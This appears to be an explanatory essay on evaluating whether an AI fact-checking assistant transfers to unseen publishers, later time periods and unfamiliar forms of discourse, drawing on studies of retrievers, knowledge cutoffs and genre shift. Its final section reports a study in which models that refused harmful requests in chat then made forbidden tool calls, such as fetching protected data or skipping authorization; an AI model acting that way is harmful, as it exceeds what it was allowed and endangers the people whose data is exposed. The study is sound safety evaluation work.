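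The makers can adapt the masking test by deleting the document and keeping only the claim. If the assistant still judged 70% of the claims correctly on a test where the two answers were equally common, its 20-point advantage over guessing would come from the wording of the claims or from facts it already knew.

### Source-style collapse in tool retrieval

The largest loss is in tool retrieval. An AI agent with access to thousands of tools can't read every description, so a retriever first selects a few tools for each request. Liu and colleagues used ToolRet, a benchmark that combines requests from many sources. They fine-tuned a retriever on 1,100 requests in the long, task-like style of one source, ToolBench, and tested it on the others, keeping the collection of tools fixed. They measured coverage, the share of requests for which at least one right tool is among the 20 selected.

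| Source of the requests | Base retriever | Fine-tuned on ToolBench-style requests | Fine-tuned on 19 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 73.4% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| APIGen | 82.9% | 0.7% | 96.6% |
| ToolACE | 79.4% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| UltraTool | 69.4% | 8.3% | 98.6% |

Fine-tuning removed coverage that the base retriever already had. It raised coverage by 18.4 points on ToolBench requests but lowered it by 82.2 points on APIGen requests. Harder requests can't explain this loss, because the base retriever did better on APIGen than on ToolBench, and APIGen's requests share more words with the descriptions of the right tools. Further training on only 20 APIGen examples restored coverage there to 93.2%, although training on five had no effect.

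The wording of requests differs so much by source that a classifier using only weighted word frequencies, choosing among 12 sources, named the right one for 87.5% of requests. Across all 19 sources, coverage tended to be lower when a source's word frequencies differed more from those of the training requests. The correlation was −0.85 with each source weighted by its number of requests, and −0.61 with all sources weighted equally.

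Liu and colleagues then tried to reproduce the collapse by changing only the style. They had a language model rewrite 100 ToolBench requests in the styles of five other sources, keeping the correct tools the same. The fine-tuned retriever's coverage fell most on the ToolACE style, from 92% to 83%. The base retriever also lost nine points on those rewrites, from 75% to 66%, so the rewritten requests may simply have been harder. On the other four styles, the fine-tuned retriever's coverage was between 89% and 93%.

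The style of the requests alone therefore explains little of the collapse. A real change of source also changes which tools are right and how their descriptions are written, and the retriever may have learned to favor descriptions like those in ToolBench. Liu and colleagues also generated both requests and tool descriptions in two artificial styles. A retriever fine-tuned on the short API template style covered 82.6% of requests in that style and 43.0% in the other, where the base retriever covered 72.1%. This loss is substantial but much smaller than the one between real sources.

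The layout of the descriptions isn't the main cause. When Liu and colleagues put every tool into the same template and retrained the retriever, its coverage across the mixed sources fell only from 22.3% to 21.7%. But the template kept each tool's original description, so the wording could still matter.

The makers could run a similar test by rewriting articles from the 12 publishers in the style of a held-out publisher, with the facts and the right answers unchanged. They should run the base model on the rewritten articles too. Otherwise they might mistake a drop in scores caused by clumsy rewriting for a loss of transfer.

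### Whole benchmarks and regions of one source

A benchmark is also a source, since its authors choose the questions and scoring rules. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts which of 3,811 language models will answer a given question correctly. It describes each model by its estimated mastery of 100 skills, learned from the models' answers to questions in five benchmarks. On a random fifth of the questions, left out of training, the system predicted whether models would answer correctly with an AUC of 0.72. This test is in-distribution in the sense used here, because the held-out questions come from the same five benchmarks, although *SKILLEVAL* calls it out-of-distribution because the questions are new.

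They also trained the system on three of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, and the AUC fell to 0.47, or about chance. This combined figure covers two different outcomes, which appear when the system has to choose a model for each question:

| Held-out benchmark | Random choice | Strongest single model | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 41.5% | 46.7% | 47.0% |
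| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 43.7% | 73.1% | 41.0% |

On MuSR the system did as well as always using the strongest model, but on IFEval it did worse than choosing at random. Arda and colleagues point out that MuSR's skills overlap with those of a benchmark used in training, whereas 14 of the 62 skills in IFEval had no training questions. But only 23% of IFEval's questions involve one of these 14 skills, so this is at most a partial explanation.

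The two benchmarks were only partly held out, because Arda and colleagues had derived the list of skills from the text of all the questions, including those in the benchmarks. This leak gives no reason to doubt the poor result.

A test can also hold out part of a source. *From Knowledge Access to Source Learning* (Fu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as a body of material that an agent uses repeatedly, such as a code repository or a set of government documents. The paper's system, SourceLearn, studies the source, practices on some questions about it and keeps notes. Compared with a system that only searches the source for each question, SourceLearn was 14.9 points more accurate on regions of the source that the practice questions had touched and 12.1 points more accurate on other regions.

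SourceLearn retained 81% of its gain in regions of the source that no practice question had touched. This is a much weaker test than one on a new source, because SourceLearn had already studied the whole source, and most of the gain came from that study. Before any practice, it was already 10.9 points ahead in the regions that practice would touch and 9.3 points ahead in the others. Practice then added 4.0 and 2.8 points respectively, and the 2.8 points are better evidence than the 81% that practice carries over. The test fits the aim of Fu and colleagues, who want an agent to become competent with one particular source. The equivalent test for the makers' assistant would use new articles from the 12 publishers.

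### Sources that the base model has already read

The eight held-out publishers may not be new to the assistant, because its base model may have been pretrained on their websites. A leave-one-publisher-out split controls only the fine-tuning data, so it can't rule this out.

The makers can respond by limiting the claim to what fine-tuning added. The assistant and the base model had the same exposure during pretraining, so the makers can rely on the gain retained and claim that 59% of the improvement carries over to publishers absent from the fine-tuning data.

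This response assumes that earlier exposure helps both models equally, which may be false. The base model might retain an article's content but be unable to use it to judge a claim, and fine-tuning on other publishers' articles could teach it to do so. Some of the assistant's 13-point lead on the eight publishers would then depend on earlier exposure to their articles. The makers can test for this with publishers whose articles were never online, such as a trade newsletter sent only to subscribers. If the assistant also led the base model by 13 points there, earlier exposure would be an unlikely explanation. If it led by only five, the makers should suspect that much of its lead on the eight publishers depends on familiar text, unless the newsletter is harder in other ways.

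Prior exposure can't explain a loss such as the tool retriever's on APIGen, because the base retriever had the same exposure. But the limited claim is not enough for someone deciding whether to use the assistant on a publisher with no public archive. That person needs to know how often the assistant is right on such a publisher, and the 71% on the eight publishers may be too high.

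## Testing on later time periods

The base model may have been pretrained on articles from the eight held-out publishers, but not on articles that appeared after its release. A test on later articles can therefore be both different from the training data and independent of it. For this, the makers have to choose which date counts, set a boundary, leave a gap after it and test in several successive periods. The 12 publishers and the search tool stay the same.

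### Which date counts

A news article has at least four dates: when the event happened, when the article was written, when it was published, and when a crawler copied the page from the web. An article published in May 2025 may describe a budget vote from 2022, and a crawler may copy it in 2026. The makers' claim is about articles published after 2024, so they should sort by publication date. To learn how the assistant handles facts newer than its training data, they would sort by event date instead. The crawl date is a poor substitute for either, because a page crawled in 2026 may be ten years old.

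Thomas and colleagues had to choose which dates to use when they assembled 12 dated datasets to study how scores change over time. For questions about news, they used the article's date rather than the question's. For software vulnerabilities, they used the publication date rather than the year in the identifier. One dataset of scientific papers uses the date of an update to the paper's record, so an old paper can count as recent.

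### The boundary and the gap

The boundary must come after the last article in the fine-tuning data, from December 2024, and after the last text in the base model's pretraining data, whose date the makers don't know. Suppose the base model's developer released it in March 2025 and stated a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, meaning that the training data supposedly contains nothing later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. It can't extend past the release date unless the developer later changes the model or adds new information to its standing instructions.

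The test therefore starts in April 2025. Leaving out January to March also removes many follow-up stories that repeat paragraphs from the December articles. The search tool can still reveal later answers, so it needs separate controls.

They then divide the later articles into half-years and collect 2,000 pairs from each. With only one later period, they couldn't tell a steady decline from the effect of one unusual event, such as an election. The instructions to the assistant should state the same date throughout, or none. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that some implausible dates made small Llama models refuse questions, which the scoring counted as wrong answers. With plausible dates, the resulting drop in scores nearly vanished, but individual answers still changed.

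### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

A model's knowledge can also end long before its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a resource as the date of the version that the model predicts best. To find it for Wikipedia, they measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on monthly versions of 5,000 pages from 2016 to 2023. For models trained on the Pile, an open text collection, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. For the RedPajamas models it was in 2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

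Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for such mismatches. New web crawls contain a lot of old material, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, so older versions of a page can outnumber the newest one. Another model, FalconRW, best fitted versions of Wikipedia from around January 2020. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but its training data contained copies from other websites.

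Tests of factual knowledge also show mismatches between models' stated and measured cutoffs. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. To measure knowledge, they excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340 facts. For interest-rate decisions, they averaged the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged rates, so that always answering "unchanged" would score a third. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer states, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. For GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a measured cutoff of September 2023 and a declared cutoff of July 2024, while the model itself answered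 September 2021.

The makers shouldn't start the test earlier just because the measured cutoff is early. Qian and colleagues place the cutoff where a model's accuracy has fallen halfway from its earlier level to the level expected from guessing, which roughly marks the end of its dependable knowledge. The model may still know some later facts, and a test pair loses its independence if even one article in the training data reveals the answer.

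Asking the model what it knows is also an unreliable check. GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts, and it correctly answered 61% of those it said it didn't know. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if it were the month before the event, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. So the makers can't turn a 2023 article into a test of later periods by telling the assistant that it is still 2022.

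### New facts, new language or harder items

Suppose the assistant scores 84% on new articles from 2019 to 2024, then 82%, 80% and 76% in the three half-years from April 2025 to September 2026. The 8-point drop in the last half-year may have occurred because the articles depend on facts newer than the training data, because their language or topics have changed, or because they are simply harder.

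Training a second model on the later period helps show how much of a drop in score comes from harder items. If a model trained on other articles from the last half-year scores 81% on that period's test items, about 3 points of the 8-point drop come from harder items and 5 from a loss of transfer.

The makers can measure how much of the loss comes from new facts by supplying those facts. For example, a claim might mention "the finance minister" when the article gives only the name of someone appointed in 2025. Suppose a fifth of the pairs need such background, and the assistant scores 60% on them and 80% on the others, or 76% overall. If adding a line stating the missing fact raises its score on that fifth to 75%, its overall score rises to 79%. New facts then account for about 3 points of the loss, leaving 2 for language, topics and chance. The makers should add similar lines to older pairs,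 because the extra line might help regardless of the period.

Language and topics are harder to separate, but Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on HellaSwag, a modern test in which a system picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Its accuracy was 36.1% on the original test and 36.2% after they removed examples with modern topics. They then had another model rewrite 2,048 of the remaining examples in older prose, turning "baking cookies" into "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

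A change in difficulty alone would probably have moved both models in the same direction, so the language style must have mattered. The makers could ask an editor to rewrite some of the 2026 articles in the style of 2020 without changing the facts. They should expect a much smaller effect, since news prose changes little in six years.

### Excess loss

Thomas and colleagues removed differences in difficulty by training a separate model for each year in each of three collections of web text. The collections all begin in 2013 and end in 2022, 2024 and 2025. They trained each model, which had 411 million parameters, from scratch on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single year of one collection. They then measured how well each model predicted unseen text from every year.

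Let L(s,t) be the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. The excess loss is

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t).

Here, L(t,t) is the loss of a model trained on the test year itself. Excess loss is therefore a target drop measured in loss instead of accuracy. The following invented numbers show why the subtraction matters, with the excess loss in brackets:

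| Training year s | Test year 2016 | Test year 2020 | Test year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.00 (0) | 2.96 (0.06) | 2.95 (0.15) |
| 2020 | 3.04 (0.04) | 2.90 (0) | 2.86 (0.06) |
| 2024 | 3.09 (0.09) | 2.93 (0.03) | 2.80 (0) |

The 2016 model has a loss of 3.00 on text from its own year and 2.95 on text from 2024. The second loss is lower because the 2024 text is easier to predict. A model trained on 2024 text reaches 2.80 on it, so the 2016 model has an excess loss of 0.15 due to its older training data. In the opposite direction, the 2024 model has an excess loss of only 0.09 on the 2016 text.

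The real results have the same pattern. In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighboring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. Developers face this larger loss because they can only train on past data.

One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that only the later text discusses events from both periods. The dating method probably contributes too, because the collections sort pages by the year they were crawled, and a 2022 crawl contains pages from 2015. A model trained on the later crawl has therefore trained on some text from the earlier period. This mixing probably also makes the measured losses smaller than they would be if each model had trained only on text written in a single year.

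Some of the change comes from the crawler rather than the web. The composition of all three collections changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of websites doubled in one and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl, the archive behind all three, had just expanded its coverage to pages within two links of a list of a million popular sites. Publishers' archives can change in the same way. If one of the 12 publishers put its regional editions online in 2025, the later test would contain a new kind of article as well as newer articles.

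### Predicting the next period's score

Thomas and colleagues also scored finished models on their 12 datasets, which include medical questions, patents and court decisions. The same model can do better on newer material in one task and worse on newer material in another. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, did better on questions about more recent news articles in StreamingQA, which covers 2007 to 2020, but worse on more recent papers in SCIDOCA, which tests filling in missing citations in papers from 2012 to 2025.

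Neither trend alone shows how well competence transfers. The news questions all concern years long before GPT-5.6, and the web may contain more about the later of those years. In SCIDOCA, the system chooses among all the works a paper cites, so questions become harder if papers cite more works. No target-trained model for each year was available to separate these effects.

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system may care more about its next score than about the cause of that score. Relying on a benchmark score pooled over many years assumes that the future will resemble the average of those years. Thomas and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 open models, six of which they also ran in a mode that writes out its reasoning, for a total of 19. They compared three ways of predicting the next score: the average of all earlier scores, the latest score alone, and a forecast from Chronos-2,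 a general time-series forecasting model. They ran the same comparison for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems sorted by release month. The table gives each method's average error in points on a 100-point scale.

| Prediction | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month, 10 datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
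| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Predicting from the latest score instead of the average cut the error by about a third for yearly predictions, about a fifth for monthly ones and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. Some LiveCodeBench problems are older than the models' cutoffs, so earlier exposure might have raised the older scores. When both the history and the target were limited to months after each model's cutoff, the latest score still had 39.0% less error than the average, so earlier exposure can't explain most of the gain.

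The assistant's three later scores average 79.3%, but the latest is 76%. The makers should estimate 76% for the next half-year, though even that may be too high because the scores have been falling.

Old scores can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On a dataset where models assign scientific papers to subject categories, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical average for all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues predicted, but Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them.

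But predicting scores more accurately doesn't always lead to a better choice of model. For monthly predictions, using the latest score reduced the error but picked the best model less often than using the historical average did. Most of the reduction came from changes that affected all models alike, such as an unusually hard month, which don't alter the ranking. After Thomas and colleagues removed this shared error, the advantage of the latest score shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 still had a 23.3% advantage and also made better choices.

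### Extrapolating the model itself

If scores follow a trend, a developer might hope to predict next year's model by extrapolating the trend in the model's parameters. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on news, scientific papers, satellite images and yearbook photos. The loss from not updating a model can be large. In one news summarization task, a model trained once in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than a model updated monthly.

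They trained a series of models in time order, starting each from the previous one. One way to estimate a future model is to average past ones. Another is to continue in the direction of the latest change:

future parameters ≈ θ(t) + α · [θ(t) − θ(t−Δ)] ÷ Δ

Here, θ(t) denotes the latest model's parameters, θ(t−Δ) those of an earlier model, and α the step size. Madaan and colleagues also tried shrinking all the latest parameters towards zero, hoping to make the model less overconfident.

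No method consistently beat the latest model unchanged. Averaging and extrapolation usually made the results worse. Shrinking the parameters helped on the two tasks that used news text from successive months, but not on the four datasets from Wild-Time, a benchmark for changes over time. Madaan and colleagues also searched for the best α using future data, which a developer wouldn't have. The best α was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means a step backwards.

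A test on later periods can also lose its independence if data from those periods is used to choose settings such as α. An earlier study had reported successful extrapolation, but it had used future data in this way. Madaan and colleagues instead chose the α that would have best predicted the present from the past, and used it for the future. The makers should choose every setting of the assistant this way, including the prompt, and settle them all before they look at any article from after the boundary.

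The experiments used models of at most 770 million parameters, and several datasets had only one time point per year. Results might differ with larger models and more frequent time points. But no method can guarantee good results without an assumption about how the data will change, because the future can differ from the past in any way. Labeling recent data is more dependable. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a model to classify software vulnerabilities, using the same number of labeled examples either from all earlier years or from only the latest one. Training on the latest year gave 2.63 points higher accuracy in the following year on average.

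### Models trained only on old text

A test on articles from 2026 covers at most a few years of change. Training a model only on old text allows much longer gaps, since everything written afterwards can serve as test material. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model at its release. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

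Levine, Duvenaud and Radford asked whether models of this kind can learn to program, a skill that didn't exist in 1930. They gave a series of these models problems in the programming language Python, with a few other Python functions as examples, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The models did far worse than others of the same design trained on modern web text, but they improved slowly with size. All their correct solutions were single-line programs or small changes to an example. One problem included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places. The model wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus.

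This is evidence that a modest skill transferred across a very large gap. The examples supplied the syntax, and with 100 attempts the model could get credit for a guess that rarely works. But it still had to put the change in the right place, and it is unlikely to have seen Python code in old books.

Levine and colleagues tested whether later events are new to talkie by measuring how poorly it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder to predict, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for TypewriterLM in a test with 2,344 events. A modern Llama model's loss stayed roughly flat, so later descriptions aren't harder for every model.

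A cutoff of 1930 doesn't give a model the viewpoint of that year, however, because its training text covers a much longer period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write as people would have written in particular years between 1831 and 1930. A program trained to date texts placed output from the chat version of talkie an average of 12.6 years too late, compared with 4.0 years for GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on modern text. Underwood and colleagues suggest that talkie's training data contains more text from the later decades.

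Some later material reached both models despite extensive filtering. An earlier, smaller version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws of the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter version also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say such leaks can come from modern documents with wrong dates and from old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

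Luo and colleagues measured the leaks by asking models about events and requiring both the correct year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. One version of TypewriterLM met this standard for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, or about one event in 1,168. The model failed on nearly 94% of the earlier events, although its training text must have covered many of them, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the training data lacked the event. The low figure for later events is therefore limited evidence that few leaks occurred.

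The filter on TypewriterLM's training data was meant to remove everything after 1913, but the model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were later volumes of a series on US mineral resources that began in 1882 and of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library's catalog can date every volume of such a series by the year of the first, so the later volumes passed the filter.

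The makers' data could contain the same error if a publisher keeps adding to one page as a story continues but leaves the date of the first report on it. A page dated November 2024 might then include paragraphs from 2026, and the assistant would have trained on events that the makers meant to keep for the test. To find such pages, the makers can compare each page with archived copies from before the boundary, or search the training articles for names and events that first appeared after it.

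## Testing on unfamiliar forms of discourse

An article from a new publisher or a later year is still a news article. The makers' third claim is that the assistant, using the same search tool, also judges support in other forms of communication, such as interviews that the same publishers transcribed in the same years.

### What changes with the form

Reporters write to inform strangers, so they usually put the main fact first and say who stated it. In a cross-examination, a lawyer and a witness with opposed aims speak in turn. The decisive fact may appear in the lawyer's question, and it counts as evidence only if the witness confirms it. People in a forum thread leave out what others have already posted, and "pretty sure" may be the only sign that someone is guessing.

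Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) measured some of these differences in *GENTLE*, which compares eight unusual genres with GUM, a collection of 12 more common ones. Medical notes used the passive, which often hides who did something, about twice as often as GUM's average. Legal documents gave less background than expected, because professional readers already know it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* that questions appear almost only in dialogue.

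A new form of discourse is different from a new topic or a reworded prompt. If the training articles are about city budgets, an interview about a city budget changes the form, and an article about a football transfer changes the topic. Replacing "Is this claim supported?" with "Does the document back this claim?" changes only the prompt. A new form often brings new topics, since publishers interview athletes more often than they interview budget officers.

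### One claim in three forms

An example claim is that a city cut its library budget by a tenth. The table lists three documents that contain the figures 5.0 million and 4.5 million.

| Form | Content | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| News paragraph | "The council on Tuesday approved a library budget of 4.5 million, down from 5.0 million last year." | supported |
| Cross-examination | The lawyer asks, "So the council approved 4.5 million, down from 5.0 million?" The finance director replies, "That was the proposal." | not supported |
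| Forum thread | One user writes, "libraries had 5m last year, now 4.5." A second asks whether it passed, and the first answers, "yep, tuesday." | depends on the labeling instructions |

When the news paragraph is rewritten as a cross-examination, the right answer is no longer "supported". The lawyer's question contains everything in the paragraph, but the director confirms only a proposal. If she had replied, "Yes, on Tuesday," the answer would still be "supported". An assistant that only matches numbers would give the same answer in both cases.

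The forum thread reports the same facts, but no publisher vouches for them. If "supported" means that the document states the claim, the right answer stays the same. If it means that the document gives a reader good reason to believe the claim, annotators could reasonably disagree. The test's makers have to choose a definition in their written instructions before anyone labels the new items. Otherwise the test mixes a change of form with a change in the standard for a right answer.

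Someone who hasn't seen the original label should then judge every rewrite. If the answer to some rewrites has changed, the makers can keep them with their new labels and report them separately. Discarding them would make the test too easy, because those are the items where the form matters most.

### Natural texts and matched rewrites

The makers can build the test from existing texts in the new form, or they can rewrite news articles in that form. The publishers' transcribed interviews show how people talk, but they may differ from the news articles in topic, length and the share of supported claims. The makers can reduce these differences by choosing news articles on similar topics and balancing supported and unsupported claims in both sets.

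A model could fail on a transcript of conversation because of how someone divided the talk into turns. For a French corpus of spoken conversations, Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025), in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, consulted the corpus's creators about how to divide it. Listeners' short sounds, such as "mm", usually overlapped the other speaker's words.

Matched rewrites keep the topic and facts the same, but the rewriter can lose information or introduce their own habits. For example, a language model asked to invent a cross-examination might make every witness answer in full sentences. The test's makers can measure the effect of rewriting itself by also rewriting each article as another news article. They should use articles that were absent from training, because the assistant may otherwise recognize the facts.

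Suppose the assistant scores 84% on the original articles, 82% on the rewritten news articles and 70% on the cross-examinations. Rewriting then accounts for about 2 points of the 14-point loss, and the change of form for the other 12. A target-trained model, fine-tuned on other cross-examinations, would show how many of those 12 points training can recover. If the assistant also loses about 12 points on real interviews, neither unusual topics nor clumsy rewriting is likely to explain both losses.

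### Rewording only the instruction

A reworded prompt is a weak test of transfer to unfamiliar discourse, because the purpose, participants and content stay the same. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a reworded prompt to check a training method called Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*. The method teaches a model to recognize answers that rely on facts from after a given date, so that it will avoid such facts in its own answers.

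A small Qwen model was trained on one wording of the date limit and tested on another. The wordings included "Assume today is May 1, 2009" and "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", and the limit could come before or after the question. On short questions, the trained model revealed the later outcome in at most 1.0% of cases with the wording it had trained on and in 1.0% to 4.5% with another. The untrained model did so in 77% of cases, so nearly all of the improvement carried over.

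The result was less clear for encyclopedia-style texts. With the wording used in training, 14.2% to 16.1% of the claims in the model's texts used later facts. With another wording, the share was 16.1% to 19.0%. Ding and colleagues describe the increase as slight, but the untrained model's share was only 21.8%, so training lowered the share by about 6 to 8 percentage points with the familiar wording and about 3 to 6 with the unfamiliar one. These reductions are approximate because the 21.8% is an average over several wordings.

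### Topic, domain and language in argumentation

Research on arguments makes it possible to compare a change of form with other changes. *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023) assembles 11 tasks in which the test material differs from the training material in topic, domain or language. It compares each result with that of a model trained and tested on items from the same mix. The table gives macro F1 scores, out of 100, for one fine-tuned model, DeBERTa-v3.

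| Task | What is new in the test | Same mix | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two arguments is better | topic | 89.0 | 78.4 |
| Is an argument for, against or neutral | topic | 75.2 | 64.0 |
| Is a product review positive | product group | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| Is a comment for or against a proposal | language | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| What stance does a text take | social media, news or debate | 63.3 | 29.6 |

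Waldis and colleagues count both the product groups and the last row as changes of domain, but only the last row changes the form of the text. Kitchen and book reviews share a form, while social media posts, news texts and debate contributions differ. The model lost half a point between product groups and 33.7 points between forms. Its score of 29.6 was only 3.1 points higher than that of the same model without fine-tuning, so almost none of the benefit of training transferred to the new form.

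The change of form can't explain all of the poor performance, because the last row combines three datasets by different makers. The frequencies of the three answers also differed far more between training and test than in any of the tasks with new topics. A model that has learned to label most texts neutral will do badly where few are neutral.

Unequal answer frequencies are probably not the whole explanation either. On a task that involved judging whether one text follows from another, the score fell from 95.4 to 55.6 across three datasets, although the answer frequencies differed much less than in the stance task. Large language models given a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, did better than the fine-tuned model on these two tasks, but fine-tuning was better for new topics. The makers should therefore also test the base model with a few examples in its prompt, since it might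 judge interviews better than the assistant does.

### Genres in discourse analysis

Discourse analysis, the study of how the parts of a text fit together, long depended on newspaper articles. Braud and colleagues note that its two most used datasets consist of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the same period. GUM widened the range to 12 genres, including interviews, fiction and video blogs. GENTLE then added eight genres for testing only: dictionary entries, live esports commentary, legal documents, medical notes, poetry, mathematical proofs, course syllabuses and threat letters.

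Aoyama and colleagues trained systems on GUM and tested them on both GUM and GENTLE. One task was parsing, in which a system finds the word that each word depends on and names the relation between them. The parser got 87.2% of words right on GUM and 72.4% on GENTLE. A harder task was to build a tree of the relations between passages. The score for naming those relations fell from 49.6 on GUM to 37.6 on GENTLE.

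They also had a second person annotate a sample of each genre, which helps show whether the parser did poorly because the genre is hard or because its competence didn't transfer. The table gives the share of words on which the second annotator and the parser each matched the reference analysis.

| Genre | Second annotator | Parser |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Legal documents | 83.5% | 82.8% |
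| Dictionary entries | 73.0% | 59.0% |
| Mathematical proofs | 83.6% | 50.7% |

Dictionary entries were hard for people too, so part of the parser's low score there is probably due to the difficulty of the genre. On proofs, the second annotator did about as well as on legal documents, while the parser did 32 points worse. The result on proofs is much better evidence of failed transfer, although each sample had only about 230 words.

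Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the failure on proofs. About 24% of the words in the proofs never occur in GUM, but the figure for the medical notes is similar, at 22%, and the parser scored 83.4% on the sample of those notes. An average over all eight genres would hide this difference, so the parser's makers should report a separate score for each.

GENTLE was also part of DISRPT 2025, a competition with 39 datasets in 16 languages. Six of the datasets had no training portion. In one task, systems had to name the relation between two passages, such as cause or contrast. The winning system, by Ju and colleagues, was 73.5% accurate on GUM and 67.1% on GENTLE. Under a second annotation scheme, it scored 71.4% and 67.9%. The drops from GUM to GENTLE, 6.4 and 3.5 points, aren't comparable with those from 2023 because the task was different. Without a model trained on GENTLE's genres for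 comparison, nobody can tell how much of either drop comes from harder texts.

The winning system's prompt also included hints, such as each passage's position in the document and whether both passages had the same speaker. On one test set with no related training data, removing a group of these hints raised accuracy by nearly 5 points. Hints about position can mislead the system when it encounters a new kind of document.

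### One task spread over several turns

The clearest use of a rewriting control is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025). They split each of 600 instructions, covering six tasks including programming, arithmetic and summarizing, into small pieces of information. A model received the instruction in its original form, as a bulleted list of all the pieces, or over several turns of a conversation in which another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

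Across 15 models, scores averaged 4.9% lower than with the original instruction when it was split up and reworded as a list, and 39% lower in conversation. Splitting and rewording therefore explains little of the loss in conversation. When GPT-4.1 wrote database queries, for example, it scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 in conversation.

The models tended to propose a full answer too early, guess the missing details and then stick to their guesses. Ending the conversation with a message that repeated all the pieces raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it had scored when given only the list. The final message contained the same information as the list, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, probably caused the remaining gap.

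Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each form. In conversation, scores on the best attempts fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the best and worst attempts more than doubled. An evaluator who ran each instruction once in conversation could easily misjudge a model.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also changes when the information arrives. The assistant receives a transcribed interview all at once, so its makers shouldn't expect the same loss there. They should expect results closer to the experiment's if users paste in a document piece by piece and ask for a judgment along the way.

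### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

An agent's log is another form of discourse, in which a model calls tools as well as writing to a person. Developers mostly train and test a model's refusals of harmful requests in text. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether these refusals carry over to tool calls. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law in matched versions, including an ordinary chat message and a version that named tools the model could call. Fixed rules flagged forbidden calls, such as those that requested protected data or skipped a required authorization.

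The main measure uses only the requests that a model refused in chat:

refusals lost = requests refused in chat but followed by a forbidden call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters lost between 10% and 52% of their refusals. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B both refused about 75% of the harmful requests in chat, but Qwen lost 52% of those refusals and Llama lost 23%. A model's refusal rate in chat therefore didn't show how safely it would act.

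A low figure isn't necessarily good either. Command R lost only 10% of its refusals, but it called a tool for just 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also called tools for 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

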